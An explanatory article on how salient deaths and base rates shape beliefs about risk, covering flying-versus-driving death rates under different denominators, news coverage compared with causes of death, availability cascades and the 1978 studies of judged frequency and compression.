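# Rare, salient deaths and base rates: how noticed fatalities shape beliefs about risk

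## What is a base rate, and what makes a death salient?

People learn how deadly something is from two kinds of evidence, base rates and salient deaths. A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined period or amount of exposure, such as deaths per billion passenger-miles. A salient death is one that people notice and remember because it is vivid, unusual, recent, close or widely reported. Psychologists who study risk perception (how people judge dangers) have argued since the 1970s about how much each contributes. A popular view is that a few salient deaths shape public belief more than statistics do. The standard example is that many people feel less safe in an airliner than in a car, even though airliners have a much lower death rate per passenger-mile.

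### Flying and driving

The latest official US figures for deaths per passenger-mile cover 2023. A passenger-mile is one person travelling one mile, so two people in a car that goes ten miles add twenty. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, a nonprofit's summary of Department of Transportation data, lists 0.53 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles for people in cars and trucks and 0.003 for people in aircraft. The air figure is rounded from about 0.0026, based on 20 deaths over 773 billion passenger-miles, so a mile by car was about 200 times as deadly as a mile by air.

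That ratio holds only for miles. Here is the same year with other denominators:

| Deaths per | Flying | Driving | Driving relative to flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| billion passenger-miles | 0.026 | 5.3 | about 200 times |
| billion trips | 24 | 98 | about 4 times |
| billion hours of travel | 10 | 210 | about 20 times |
| million residents per year | 0.06 | 71 | about 1,200 times |

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 819 million domestic airline boardings in 2023, which works out to one death for every 41 million boardings. For cars, the bureau reports that the average American made 831 local trips in 2022, 86.8 percent of them by personal motor vehicle. Across 340 million residents, that comes to about 245 billion car trips a year. According to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the National Highway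 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 24,017 deaths among people in passenger vehicles in 2023, or about one for every 10 million car trips. The death rate per car trip is therefore about four times the rate per airline boarding. This estimate is rough, because Americans reported far more trips in 2017 than in 2022, and using the 2017 number lowers the ratio to below three.

Flying loses most of its advantage when risk is measured per trip, because flights are usually much longer than drives. The average passenger boarding a domestic flight travels about 940 miles, while Americans make more car trips for shopping and errands than for any other purpose.

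The hourly row assumes that a car travels at 40 miles an hour and an airliner at 400. An hour in the air then covers ten times as many miles, so the 200-fold gap shrinks to about 20-fold. The last row divides both death counts by the same population, so the ratio between the risks is 24,017 to 20. That gap is so wide partly because Americans drive far more than they fly. Only about half of them fly in a given year, so among people who fly the annual risk doubles, to about one in 8.5 million.

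Which row to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing how to make a single 900-mile journey should compare equal distances: about one chance in 200,000 of dying by car, against one in 40 million on a single flight. A health official deciding where to spend money would look at deaths per resident. The per-trip row suits a narrower question, how dangerous the next ordinary outing is. (Aircraft accidents also cluster around take-off and landing, so a per-mile rate makes long flights look better than short ones.)

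Newer road figures use yet another denominator, vehicle-miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. Both rates are about twice the 0.53 above, though the roads have not become more dangerous. A vehicle-mile counts the car once however many people are in it, and NHTSA's total includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Of the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024, 22,713 were in passenger vehicles.

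### Counts, rates and reference groups

Written out, a base rate is a fraction:

base rate = deaths in the reference group ÷ exposure of the reference group

The reference group is the set of people, trips or vehicles that a rate covers. Exposure is how much contact the group has with the danger, measured in miles, hours, trips or years of life. A person's own risk is roughly the rate times their own exposure. At 5.3 deaths per billion miles, someone who rides 10,000 miles a year in cars has an annual risk of dying in a car of about one in 19,000.

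A count of deaths can mislead if it isn't divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles traveled. In 2023, nearly four times as many Americans died in cars and light trucks as on motorcycles (24,017 against 6,366). Per passenger-mile, though, motorcycles were about 58 times as deadly, at 30.6 deaths per 100 million miles by USAFacts' figures. Counts can also mislead in comparisons over time. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) records 36 deaths on American roads in its first year, when the country's 8,000 registered vehicles covered only 100 million miles. That rate of 36 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles was about thirty times the rate in 2024, although the 2024 count was more than a thousand times higher.

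The choice of reference group matters as much as the denominator. In 2025 the estimated road death rate ranged from 0.47 per 100 million vehicle-miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Rates also differ by seat belt use. Among people who died in passenger vehicles in 2024 and whose belt use was known, 48 percent were unbelted, while surveys found that about 91 percent of adults in front seats wear belts. If those two figures describe the same population, unbelted occupants died at nine or ten times the rate of belted ones, and the national rate describes neither group well. The belt itself probably doesn't account for all of that difference, since people who don't wear one may also drive faster or later at night.

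"Flying" is an even looser category. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* counts 321 civil aviation deaths in 2024, none on a scheduled airline. Nearly all happened in general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying. Of the 787 air travel deaths USAFacts counts from 2003 to 2023, 72 percent occurred on air taxis, small planes that passengers hire on demand, and 23 percent on scheduled commercial flights. So the 200-fold advantage above understates the safety of an ordinary airline flight. The travel blog Turbli's *The safest transport modes ranked by statistics from 10 years of data* covers 2010 to 2019, excludes commuter and private planes, and finds a 1,700-fold advantage. That decade had very few airline deaths, so the larger figure partly reflects luck as well as the narrower group.

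Luck can distort the rate of any rare event. One crash can dominate a year's total, so a rate from a single year can swing from zero to an alarming level without any change in the underlying danger. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the accident rate in world aviation fell to 1.32 per million flights while deaths rose to 394, mainly because of two crashes. Base rates for rare causes need to be based on many years of data or a great deal of exposure.

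The numerator of a death rate depends on which deaths are counted. NHTSA counts a road death only if it occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council uses a wider definition, and its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives an estimate of 18,460 deaths for that period, compared with NHTSA's 16,750. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that its rail and transit totals include deaths with no direct link to a moving service, which may overstate the risk of those modes. The bureau's older table *Fatality Rates by Mode* lists deaths of car occupants per vehicle-mile, pedestrians per capita and aircraft occupants per flight hour, so its figures can be correct and still not let a reader rank the three by risk.

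### What makes a death salient

A death's salience depends on how people learn of it and whether they remember it. Several features make a death salient, and none of them measures how often such deaths occur.

Vividness is the most obvious thing that makes a death salient. A plane crash leaves wreckage, footage and perhaps a cockpit recording, while a death from heart disease in a hospital bed leaves very little that a stranger could picture, however many people die that way. Novelty also makes a death salient, but it tends to fall as frequency rises, because something that happens every day stops being new. The first death of its kind gets more attention than the hundredth, although the hundredth is much better evidence that the danger is common.

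A death can be salient because it happened recently. In June 2026 a business jet, a B-52 bomber and a small plane full of skydivers crashed in the United States within three days, killing 21 people, and Associated Press' *A look at recent deadly aviation accidents in the US* (2026) reported all three together. Someone due to board an airliner that week would probably have had plane crashes fresh in mind, but none of the three belonged to the relevant reference group, scheduled airline flights.

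Closeness means that the victim was a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same age in the same line of work. It does carry some information about risk, because a person's social circle (the family, friends and acquaintances whose deaths they know of directly) is a rough sample in which common causes of death turn up more often than rare ones. But a sample of a few hundred people is far too small to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a hundred thousand, because in most years neither will produce a death in it.

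The number of people who die at once also affects how salient their deaths are. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., and 67 people died. More than a year and a half later, Associated Press' *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (2026) reported on the victims' relatives, who were urging Congress and regulators to act. On US roads, at the 2025 pace of about 100 deaths a day, 67 people die every 16 hours. They die in separate places, usually one to a crash (in 2024 there were 36,297 fatal crashes for 39,254 deaths), and no single event brings their families together. This grouping doesn't affect a base rate, because 67 deaths add 67 to the numerator whether they come in one collision or in 67. Counting all the collision's deaths, including those aboard the helicopter, against a single year of domestic flying at the 2023 volume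 gives about 0.09 deaths per billion passenger-miles, still a sixtieth of the rate for cars.

A death is also more salient when the victim is named, with a photograph and a family who give interviews. The name makes the death easier to remember and grieve over, but it doesn't change the number of deaths.

All of these features also describe the deaths, which are only the numerator of a base rate. People don't hear about the hundreds of millions of boardings a year that end safely, so a person who relies on salient deaths has some evidence about how people die and almost none about how many were exposed and lived. One possible explanation of how people might turn this evidence into an estimate is the availability heuristic, the idea that they judge how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind. Some deaths may instead frighten people more without changing their estimates,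 because they evoke dread, the fear attached to dangers that seem uncontrollable or catastrophic.

### Judged frequency, personal risk, concern and behaviour

Suppose a researcher surveys people a month after an airline crash. Asking how many people die in airline crashes in a typical year measures judged frequency. Asking respondents how likely they are to die in one measures perceived personal risk, and asking how worried they are about flying measures concern. The researcher could also measure behaviour by checking who cancelled a ticket. Studies often call all four "risk perception", and people then repeat a finding about one as a finding about another.

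Judged frequency is the easiest to check, because it can be compared with official statistics. Perceived personal risk also has a correct answer in principle, but that answer depends on the person's exposure and reference group. Someone who never flies can correctly say that several hundred people die in airline crashes worldwide in a bad year and that their own chance of dying in one is close to zero. A motorcyclist who knows the national death rate might believe, with or without good reason, that careful riders die much less often.

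People may worry more about one death than another because the victims were children or because somebody was to blame, even when they know exactly how rare such deaths are. Statistics can show that someone's estimate of a risk is wrong, but not how much they should worry about it. Although strong worry about a rare event is often called irrational, it may simply reflect what a person cares about.

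Behaviour is an even less direct guide to what people believe about a risk, because it also depends on money, habit and the available alternatives. A frightened passenger may board anyway because the drive would take two days. Another may give up flying after a crash because fares rose or security queues grew longer, without believing that flying is more dangerous. Some Americans who avoided planes after September 11, 2001 drove instead, but traffic figures alone cannot show that fear was the reason. A risky habit does not show that someone thinks the risk is low, either. The roughly 9 percent of front-seat adults who do not wear seat belts may know the death toll as well as anyone.

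### The claim, in two parts

The popular view that salient deaths drive public beliefs about danger combines two claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

The first claim is that salient deaths raise people's estimates of risk. To support it, a researcher has to show that the death raised judged frequency or perceived personal risk, by comparing the same people before and after, or people who heard about it with similar people who did not. A rise in worry or a fall in ticket sales is not enough, and neither is a finding that people overestimate airline deaths. People tend to overestimate small numbers of deaths and underestimate large ones whatever the cause. This pattern, called compression, would produce the same result even if no plane crash had ever made the news.

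The second claim is that salient deaths count for more than base rates, which can be false even when the first claim is true. A person might raise an estimate slightly after a crash while still relying almost entirely on the long record of safe flights. To show that the death counted for more, researchers need to know which base rates people had to begin with, because someone who never learned the statistic cannot have given it too little weight. The cleanest test is to give people both a base rate and a story of a death, and vary each separately to see which changes their estimates more. Researchers also need a benchmark for how much the estimates should change, since a death is evidence about a danger and ignoring it would be a mistake too.

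## Which deaths does the public hear about?

People hear about most deaths outside their own social circle from the news. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the causes of death in newspapers with those in official statistics and have repeatedly found large differences. Newspapers report far more on violent, sensational or catastrophic causes, such as homicide or tornadoes, than on less dramatic ones, such as diabetes.

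Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic made the first count of deaths reported in newspapers in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979). They went through six months of 1975 issues of two local papers, the Register-Guard in Oregon and the Standard-Times in Massachusetts, and recorded the number of articles about deaths, the number of deaths reported and the page area the articles took up. According to Casolino's *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020), the papers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. Combs and Slovic also found that people's estimates of how often each cause kills followed the coverage. But a 2024 study found that people do not overestimate how often dramatic causes kill, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought*.

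### Two recent counts

The latest comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu. It covers the 12 leading causes of death in the United States in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get a lot of news coverage. These 15 causes accounted for 76 percent of US deaths that year. The article compares each cause's share of those deaths with its share of the coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website.

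They counted articles with Media Cloud, a searchable database of online news. Acisu (2025) lists the search terms in a methodology document with the same title. An article counted towards a cause if it contained one of that cause's keywords and had related words within 1,000 words of each other. The second condition excludes passing mentions, such as an obituary that names cancer without discussing it. An article didn't have to report a death, so a story about insulin prices counted towards diabetes.

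Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths and got 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. The three outlets hardly differed, despite their different politics. These are the figures for the New York Times:

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage relative to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | about a tenth |
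| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | about a seventh |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 times |
| Homicide | under 1% | about 40% | 43 times |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% | over 18,000 times |

(The coverage shares for homicide and terrorism follow from the published ratios.)

*Death in the news*, a 2025 paper by Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, covers a much longer period. Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* that Isch searched 823,406 articles published by major US news outlets from 1999 to 2020 for 14 mortality risks. Isch compared the number of articles with monthly death counts and found one article for every 323 heart disease deaths and one for every three homicides, but 36 articles for every terrorism death.

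Isch also found that a risk gets only slightly more coverage when it kills more people. Changes in deaths accounted for about 2 percent of the changes in coverage. Alzheimer's coverage rose along with Alzheimer's deaths, for example, but cancer coverage had no visible connection to cancer deaths. So a reader who sees more stories about a danger this year than last has learned almost nothing about whether it is killing more people.

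### How much the ratios can bear

The terrorism ratio is the least reliable number here because it is based on 16 deaths. One more death would have lowered it by about 1,000. With the same amount of coverage, the ratio would have been about 100 if 3,000 people had died, roughly the toll of September 11, 2001, and infinite if no one had died.

The ratio also has a maximum, which is lower for more common causes of death. Because homicide caused nearly 1 percent of the deaths, its ratio could not have gone much above 100 even if the New York Times had covered nothing else. The maximum for heart disease was 3.4. Comparing homicide's ratio of 43 with terrorism's 18,000 is therefore a poor way to judge what editors prefer, since homicide got more than three times as much coverage.

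In Isch's data for 1999 to 2020, terrorism got about 12,000 times as many articles per death as heart disease, compared with about 190,000 times as many in the New York Times in 2023. For homicide, the ratios were about 100 and 450. Different outlets and keywords may explain some of the difference, but the 16-fold gap for terrorism is probably in large part because Isch's period includes the September 11 deaths.

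Another problem is that the deaths counted are American, but the articles can be about deaths anywhere. Acisu's terrorism keywords include "hostage", "suicide bomb" and "car bomb", and the count deliberately includes terrorism in conflicts. In October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages, and the war that followed got enormous coverage. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) analysed over 14,000 articles from the war's first year, though only the first twelve weeks of that year were in 2023. The homicide keywords include "killing", "shooting" and "execution", so they probably picked up war reporting too. The same mismatch exists in other years. Casolino searched the New York Times archive for the word "killed" and found that the paper has reported foreign deaths more often than domestic ones ever since the Second World War.

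Acisu tested this by using global deaths and adding causes such as malaria and tuberculosis. Homicide and terrorism still got far more coverage than their share of deaths. But that test used data from 2021, when COVID-19 dominated the news and the war in Gaza had not begun. In another test, on more than 200 US news sources, terrorism got slightly less coverage and cancer got more, but the overall pattern was similar. The direction of the skew therefore looks reliable, but the figure of 18,000 is not a good measure of its size.

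The choice of causes also affects the results. If homicide and terrorism were excluded, heart disease and cancer would receive about 15 percent of the remaining coverage instead of 7 percent, still far below their 57 percent share of the remaining deaths. The accidents category looks almost proportionate in the table, but it combines car crashes with plane crashes, so it cannot show whether newspapers favour one over the other. The category's keywords also leave out falls, which kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

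Which cause of death gets the most coverage depends on how deaths are grouped. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) groups them by underlying cause, such as tobacco, poor diet or firearms. Poor diet got the most coverage, with about 1.1 million mentions a year in Media Cloud, ahead of motor vehicles and firearms. Tobacco got the least, with about 169,000, although it caused nearly 16 percent of US deaths in 2017. The rank correlation between deaths and coverage was −0.02, so causes that killed more people did not tend to get more coverage.

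Counting rules may matter as much as categories. As the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) describes, an earlier version of the Our World in Data comparison used the New York Times and the Guardian. According to *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, cancer got 13 to 14 percent of the coverage in that version. That is about three times its share in the 2025 version. Part of the drop probably comes from the newer rule against counting single mentions, which Acisu found shrank the cancer count.

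Among diseases alone, coverage may follow deaths more closely. *Death Makes News* (Adelman and Verbrugge, 2000) compared newspaper coverage of six prominent diseases with their epidemiological rates and suggested that the deadliest get the most coverage. The evidence is thin. *Online health information*, a later analysis of newspaper articles, supports the idea, but the disease those articles mentioned most was diabetes, which kills about a seventh as many Americans as heart disease.

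### How a death becomes news

Editors can produce this skew without wanting to mislead anyone, because they look for what has changed since yesterday. Our World in Data points out that heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. A new danger can get enormous coverage before it has killed many people. According to *It Takes Two to Tango*, SARS (a newly discovered respiratory virus) and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people in 2003 but generated over 100,000 US media reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity did. Rare causes also supply plenty of new stories, since in a country of 340 million people, something that kills one in a million each year still kills nearly one person a day.

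A reporter covering a murder or a crash can also write about a named victim, a family and a sequence of events. Health reporters use personal stories too, but someone who dies after ten years of kidney disease rarely has a single dramatic day to write about. Reporters are selective even within one cause of death. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites research showing that only about 1 percent of Australian suicides reached the media and that violent methods were over-represented. Most of the studies in the review also found that the media over-report celebrity suicides.

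Casolino describes a study of a Munich tabloid in which more distant events needed more victims to be reported. Location also affects how much attention a reported death gets. The Nation's *Lives Fit for Print* found about 665 articles per death for terrorist attacks in Western countries and about one eleventh as many for attacks elsewhere.

Outlets that depend on traffic publish more of what readers choose to open. According to Nieman Lab (2019), audiences now expect updates minute by minute, which favours single events over slow trends. Our World in Data describes a feedback loop between what audiences want and what outlets publish, and points to the popularity of true-crime podcasts and disaster films. Those examples show an appetite for dramatic deaths, but not how much of the skew in coverage comes from readers rather than editors' habits. An experiment that varied headlines or story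 selection and measured clicks would be a better test.

### How repetition feeds itself

A heavily reported death can generate more coverage and talk, which make the danger seem more plausible. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls this an availability cascade. It usually starts with a salient event. Some people express alarm, and others who know little about the danger treat that alarm as evidence. Still others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to look callous or foolish. People then hear fewer reasons for doubt and more examples of the danger, which come to mind more easily. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who deliberately push the process along.

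One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is TWA Flight 800, which crashed in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism spread, and the government tightened airport security and set up a White House commission. Within 45 days the commission proposed extensive safeguards against terrorism, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. The direct cost to taxpayers was an estimated $400 million a year. When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, investigators had recovered about 95 percent of the wreckage and found no evidence of a bomb or missile. The National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded. Kuran and Sunstein argue that officials probably didn't believe the terrorism theory but publicly took it seriously because denying it would have seemed reckless.

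The case shows how a cascade might work, but it is weak evidence that one occurred. In a cascade, as Kuran and Sunstein define it, people react to other people's reactions. If millions of people hear about a crash and each independently concludes that flying is dangerous, that is not a cascade. Distinguishing a cascade from independent reactions would require evidence about who heard what from whom, and in what order. Officials might also reasonably have tightened security while the cause was unknown. Kuran and Sunstein write that they chose their cases because they illustrate the theory well, and they don't compare them with similar crashes that caused no comparable outcry.

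Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) had earlier offered a broader account in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They treat news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, public agencies, activists and friends. Each station filters the signal, interprets it and passes on a stronger or weaker version. The public's response can then have effects far from the original event. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, for example, worldwide consumption of that cheese fell by over 25 percent, including cheese from French producers. Signals can also weaken, and they list smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt among the risks that people worry about too little.

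The public's alarm at an accident may depend less on the number of deaths than on what people think it reveals about the technology. A train wreck with many victims may cause little alarm because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause much more if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could predict which events would set off a strong public response. The framework is hard to test as a whole because signals can grow or shrink at each of its many stations, so almost any outcome fits after the fact. They also reject the distinction between "true" and "distorted" risk, so it is unclear what a signal is amplified relative to. A base rate would provide a benchmark, at least for people's estimates of frequency.

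Researchers have had more success testing parts of the idea. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment by Moussaid and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain. The message changed in ways that amplified the risk. This is better evidence than a case history, though a short chain of participants is very different from a national news cycle.

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33 percent of people who often got local crime news were extremely or very concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely got it. Coverage may raise concern, but people who are already worried, or who live in more dangerous places, may also follow crime news more closely. The survey question was about concern, so the result doesn't show that people who often get crime news overestimate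 how much crime there is.

### Whether news should mirror mortality

The mismatch between news coverage and death statistics doesn't show, on its own, that editors are doing their job badly. Nieman Lab asks how much anyone could say about kidney disease every day, and Our World in Data says that a newspaper constantly covering heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business.

Some dangers also deserve attention before they have killed many people. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) argues that news is necessarily unrepresentative and that alarming coverage can draw attention to risks with catastrophic potential. The small American death toll from SARS in 2003, for example, was a poor measure of the threat, because a new contagious virus could have spread much further. A murder may also justify several articles, covering the search for a suspect, the trial and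 perhaps a proposed change in the law.

This defends editors, but anyone who treats the news as a sample of how people die will still get a badly skewed picture. In surveys cited by Our World in Data, more than 80 percent of people gave keeping up with world events as a reason for following the news.

Isch criticizes the content of the articles rather than their number. Isch labelled 1,540 articles by the kind of prevention they discussed. Those about sensational risks often covered policies, while those about chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do, such as changing their diet or exercising. Editors could add policy to their heart disease coverage without running more stories about it.

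## Do people overestimate dramatic causes of death?

News outlets give homicides and tornadoes far more space than their share of deaths would justify, so we might expect readers to overestimate these deaths. Most people who say that readers do are relying, directly or second-hand, on a single article, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which reported five experiments on how well Americans judge the number of deaths from different causes. Textbooks cite it for the claim that dramatic deaths distort people's estimates, but the largest error it describes is unrelated to drama.

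### The 1978 experiments

The researchers chose 41 causes of death. The rarest was smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, and the most common was all diseases together, which killed about 1.7 million Americans a year. In the first experiment, they showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

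Students picked the right cause in 71 percent of the pairs and League members in 77 percent. Both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, and often wrong when the gap was smaller. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students chose stroke, and on average they judged accidents to be 25 times deadlier. The students also misjudged some pairs with much larger gaps, rating tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. Only about a third of each group knew that suicide was more common than homicide.

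Choosing the right cause didn't guarantee a sensible ratio. Car crashes killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and the students' average answer was 356 times. (These averages are geometric means: the researchers multiplied n answers together and took the nth root, which stops a few enormous answers from swamping the rest.)

A pair cannot show which of its two causes people have misjudged. So in another experiment the researchers recruited 74 people through a student newspaper and asked for the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, they told 40 of them that car crashes killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. They left out four people who gave extreme answers. These are some of the results for the group that knew the car-crash figure:

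| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ actual | Estimate ÷ prediction from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 | 1.97 |
| Whooping cough | 15 | 171 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
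| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The main result, in the fourth column, is that people overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, a pattern called compression. The switch came at about 800 deaths a year. For the last column, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the average estimate from the actual number of deaths alone. A value of 1 means that people's average estimate was typical for a cause that common.

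### Compression without any drama

Compression doesn't require news coverage or vivid memories. Suppose one cause kills 10 people a year and another kills 1,000,000, and somebody has only a vague idea of either number. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten, the middle of that range is the geometric mean of the two numbers, about 3,160. If the person's answer for each cause falls halfway on that scale between the true number and 3,160, then

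estimate = √(actual deaths × 3,160)

which gives about 180 for the rare cause and about 56,000 for the common one. The person has overestimated the rare cause 18-fold and underestimated the common cause 18-fold, and the calculation never used what either of them was.

Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, analysed a 1998 survey in which 493 adults in Phoenix, Arizona, estimated the deaths from 23 causes. For causes that killed a middling number of people, a 1 percent difference in actual deaths went with a difference of only about half a percent in the estimates. Measles and fireworks each killed five Americans in 1993. The average estimates of deaths were nearly the same, at 233 for measles and 229 for fireworks, although one is an ordinary childhood disease and the other involves an explosion.

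The best-known examples of misjudged risks compare a rare, vivid cause of death with a common, undramatic one, such as tornadoes with diabetes. Compression, the tendency to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, would by itself make people overestimate tornado deaths and underestimate diabetes deaths. In the 1978 data, it accounts for a good part of both errors. The fitted curve predicts an estimate of about 380 tornado deaths, which is four times the true number, and people's actual estimates were 1.8 times that prediction. For diabetes, the curve predicts an estimate of about a sixth of the true number, and people's actual estimates were about a third of that prediction.

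Lichtenstein and colleagues considered several explanations for compression. One was that people avoid writing very large or very small numbers. The researchers thought this unlikely because other students used huge ratios without compressing them when judging how often common English words appear in print. Another was anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in mind and don't move far enough away from it. The direct-estimate experiment fit this explanation. People told that 50,000 people died in cars gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than people told that 1,000 died by electrocution. Overestimates turned into underestimates at 800 deaths a year for the car group and at roughly 250 for the electrocution group. Whether people overestimate a cause that kills 500 a year therefore depends partly on which number the researcher mentions first.

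The answer also depends on which average is used. Hakes and Viscusi's respondents estimated 41,962 deaths from heart disease by the geometric mean, when the true number was 720,000. The arithmetic mean was 748,231, which was close only because a few people gave very large estimates. For botulism, which actually killed two people, the arithmetic mean was 13,754. The geometric mean was close to the median for every cause, so it better describes a typical respondent's estimate.

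### The errors that compression leaves

People estimated four times as many deaths from homicide as from diabetes, although diabetes killed twice as many. Compression, the tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, can't explain this reversal. Lichtenstein and colleagues used the term secondary bias for how far a cause's estimate falls above or below what its frequency would predict. Secondary biases in the two groups who made direct estimates had a correlation of 0.91, so the errors weren't random.

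People's estimates for dramatic causes such as floods, tornadoes, botulism, homicide and accidents were above the curve, while their estimates for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stroke and heart disease, which Lichtenstein and colleagues described as "quiet killers", were below it. The dramatic causes were overestimated relative to the curve, not necessarily relative to the true number of deaths. People's estimate of homicides was less than half the true number, and it counts as an overestimate only because they would have guessed even lower for a quiet cause that killed as many people.

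Some causes don't fit the pattern. Lightning is violent and sudden, but people's estimate was a third of what the curve predicts. Their estimate for deaths in pregnancy, childbirth and abortion was three times what the curve predicts, and the researchers suggested that students knew more about dangers to young adults than about diseases of old age. If so, that difference in knowledge, rather than a lack of drama, would explain some of the low estimates for stroke, stomach cancer and diabetes.

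To test the role of the news, the researchers counted the deaths reported in the Eugene Register-Guard, the students' local paper, over 184 days in 1975. The counts correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with the two groups' secondary biases. Another 61 students reported whether anyone they knew had died of each cause, and those reports correlated at only 0.19 with the biases. Taken alone, the 1978 data favour the newspaper explanation, but they come from one town and one age group, and Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed.

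The researchers also tested whether people could correct their own estimates. In one study, 30 students read a warning that publicity, memorable features and ease of imagination can inflate estimates, and then judged 31 of the pairs. They did no better than 22 students who had read no warning. In a second study, the researchers showed participants 19 answers from the first experiment, told them that every one was badly wrong and asked for better ones. Participants who also read an explanation of the bias moved closer to the truth 53.8 percent of the time, and those who didn't read it did so 52.4 percent of the time, both little better than changing each answer in a random direction.

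The warnings may have failed because people cannot tell how much publicity has affected them, or because the participants had never known how many people die of tuberculosis and a warning about bias does not include that number.

### Do people know the risks that matter to them?

Learning death tolls takes time, and most people have no use for national totals. The economists Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, reanalysed the 1978 evidence on the assumption that information is scarce, and concluded that the data do not rule out unbiased estimates. They took into account how often each cause kills people of the respondent's own age, since a 20-year-old who guesses far too low on stroke may have a fair idea of what kills 20-year-olds. They thought people have good reason to learn about the dangers of their jobs, which could explain why other researchers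 had found less bias in beliefs about those dangers.

In *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001) reported a follow-up survey. They found no evidence that people underestimate common risks, and only a slight tendency to overestimate extremely rare ones. They attributed that tendency to truncation. Nobody can answer below zero, so when a cause kills two people a year, nearly every wrong answer is too high. Like the 1978 researchers, they found that answers shifted with the starting number people were given.

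Other evidence suggests that people misjudge their own risks too. *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects* (Armantier, 2006) compared people's estimates for their own age group with their estimates for the whole population. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones in both cases, and this compression was no smaller in the own-age answers, as it should have been if people knew their own risks. Their own-age answers did agree more closely with one another and came closer to the right order, so people may know somewhat more about their own risks. Armantier also found that when people answer two such surveys in a row, their answers to the first anchor their answers to the second, which may explain why an earlier study reached a different result.

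Hakes and Viscusi's survey supports the view that ignorance causes much of the compression. College graduates estimated 82,571 heart disease deaths on average, about three times non-graduates' 27,768 but still far too low. In the 2003 discussion-paper version, Hakes and Viscusi also report that sensitivity to differences between causes rises with age and peaks between 50 and 60. We would expect both results if people learn slowly about death tolls. Neither result shows that a typical person's estimates are unbiased, and the sample was two-thirds women and came from one city.

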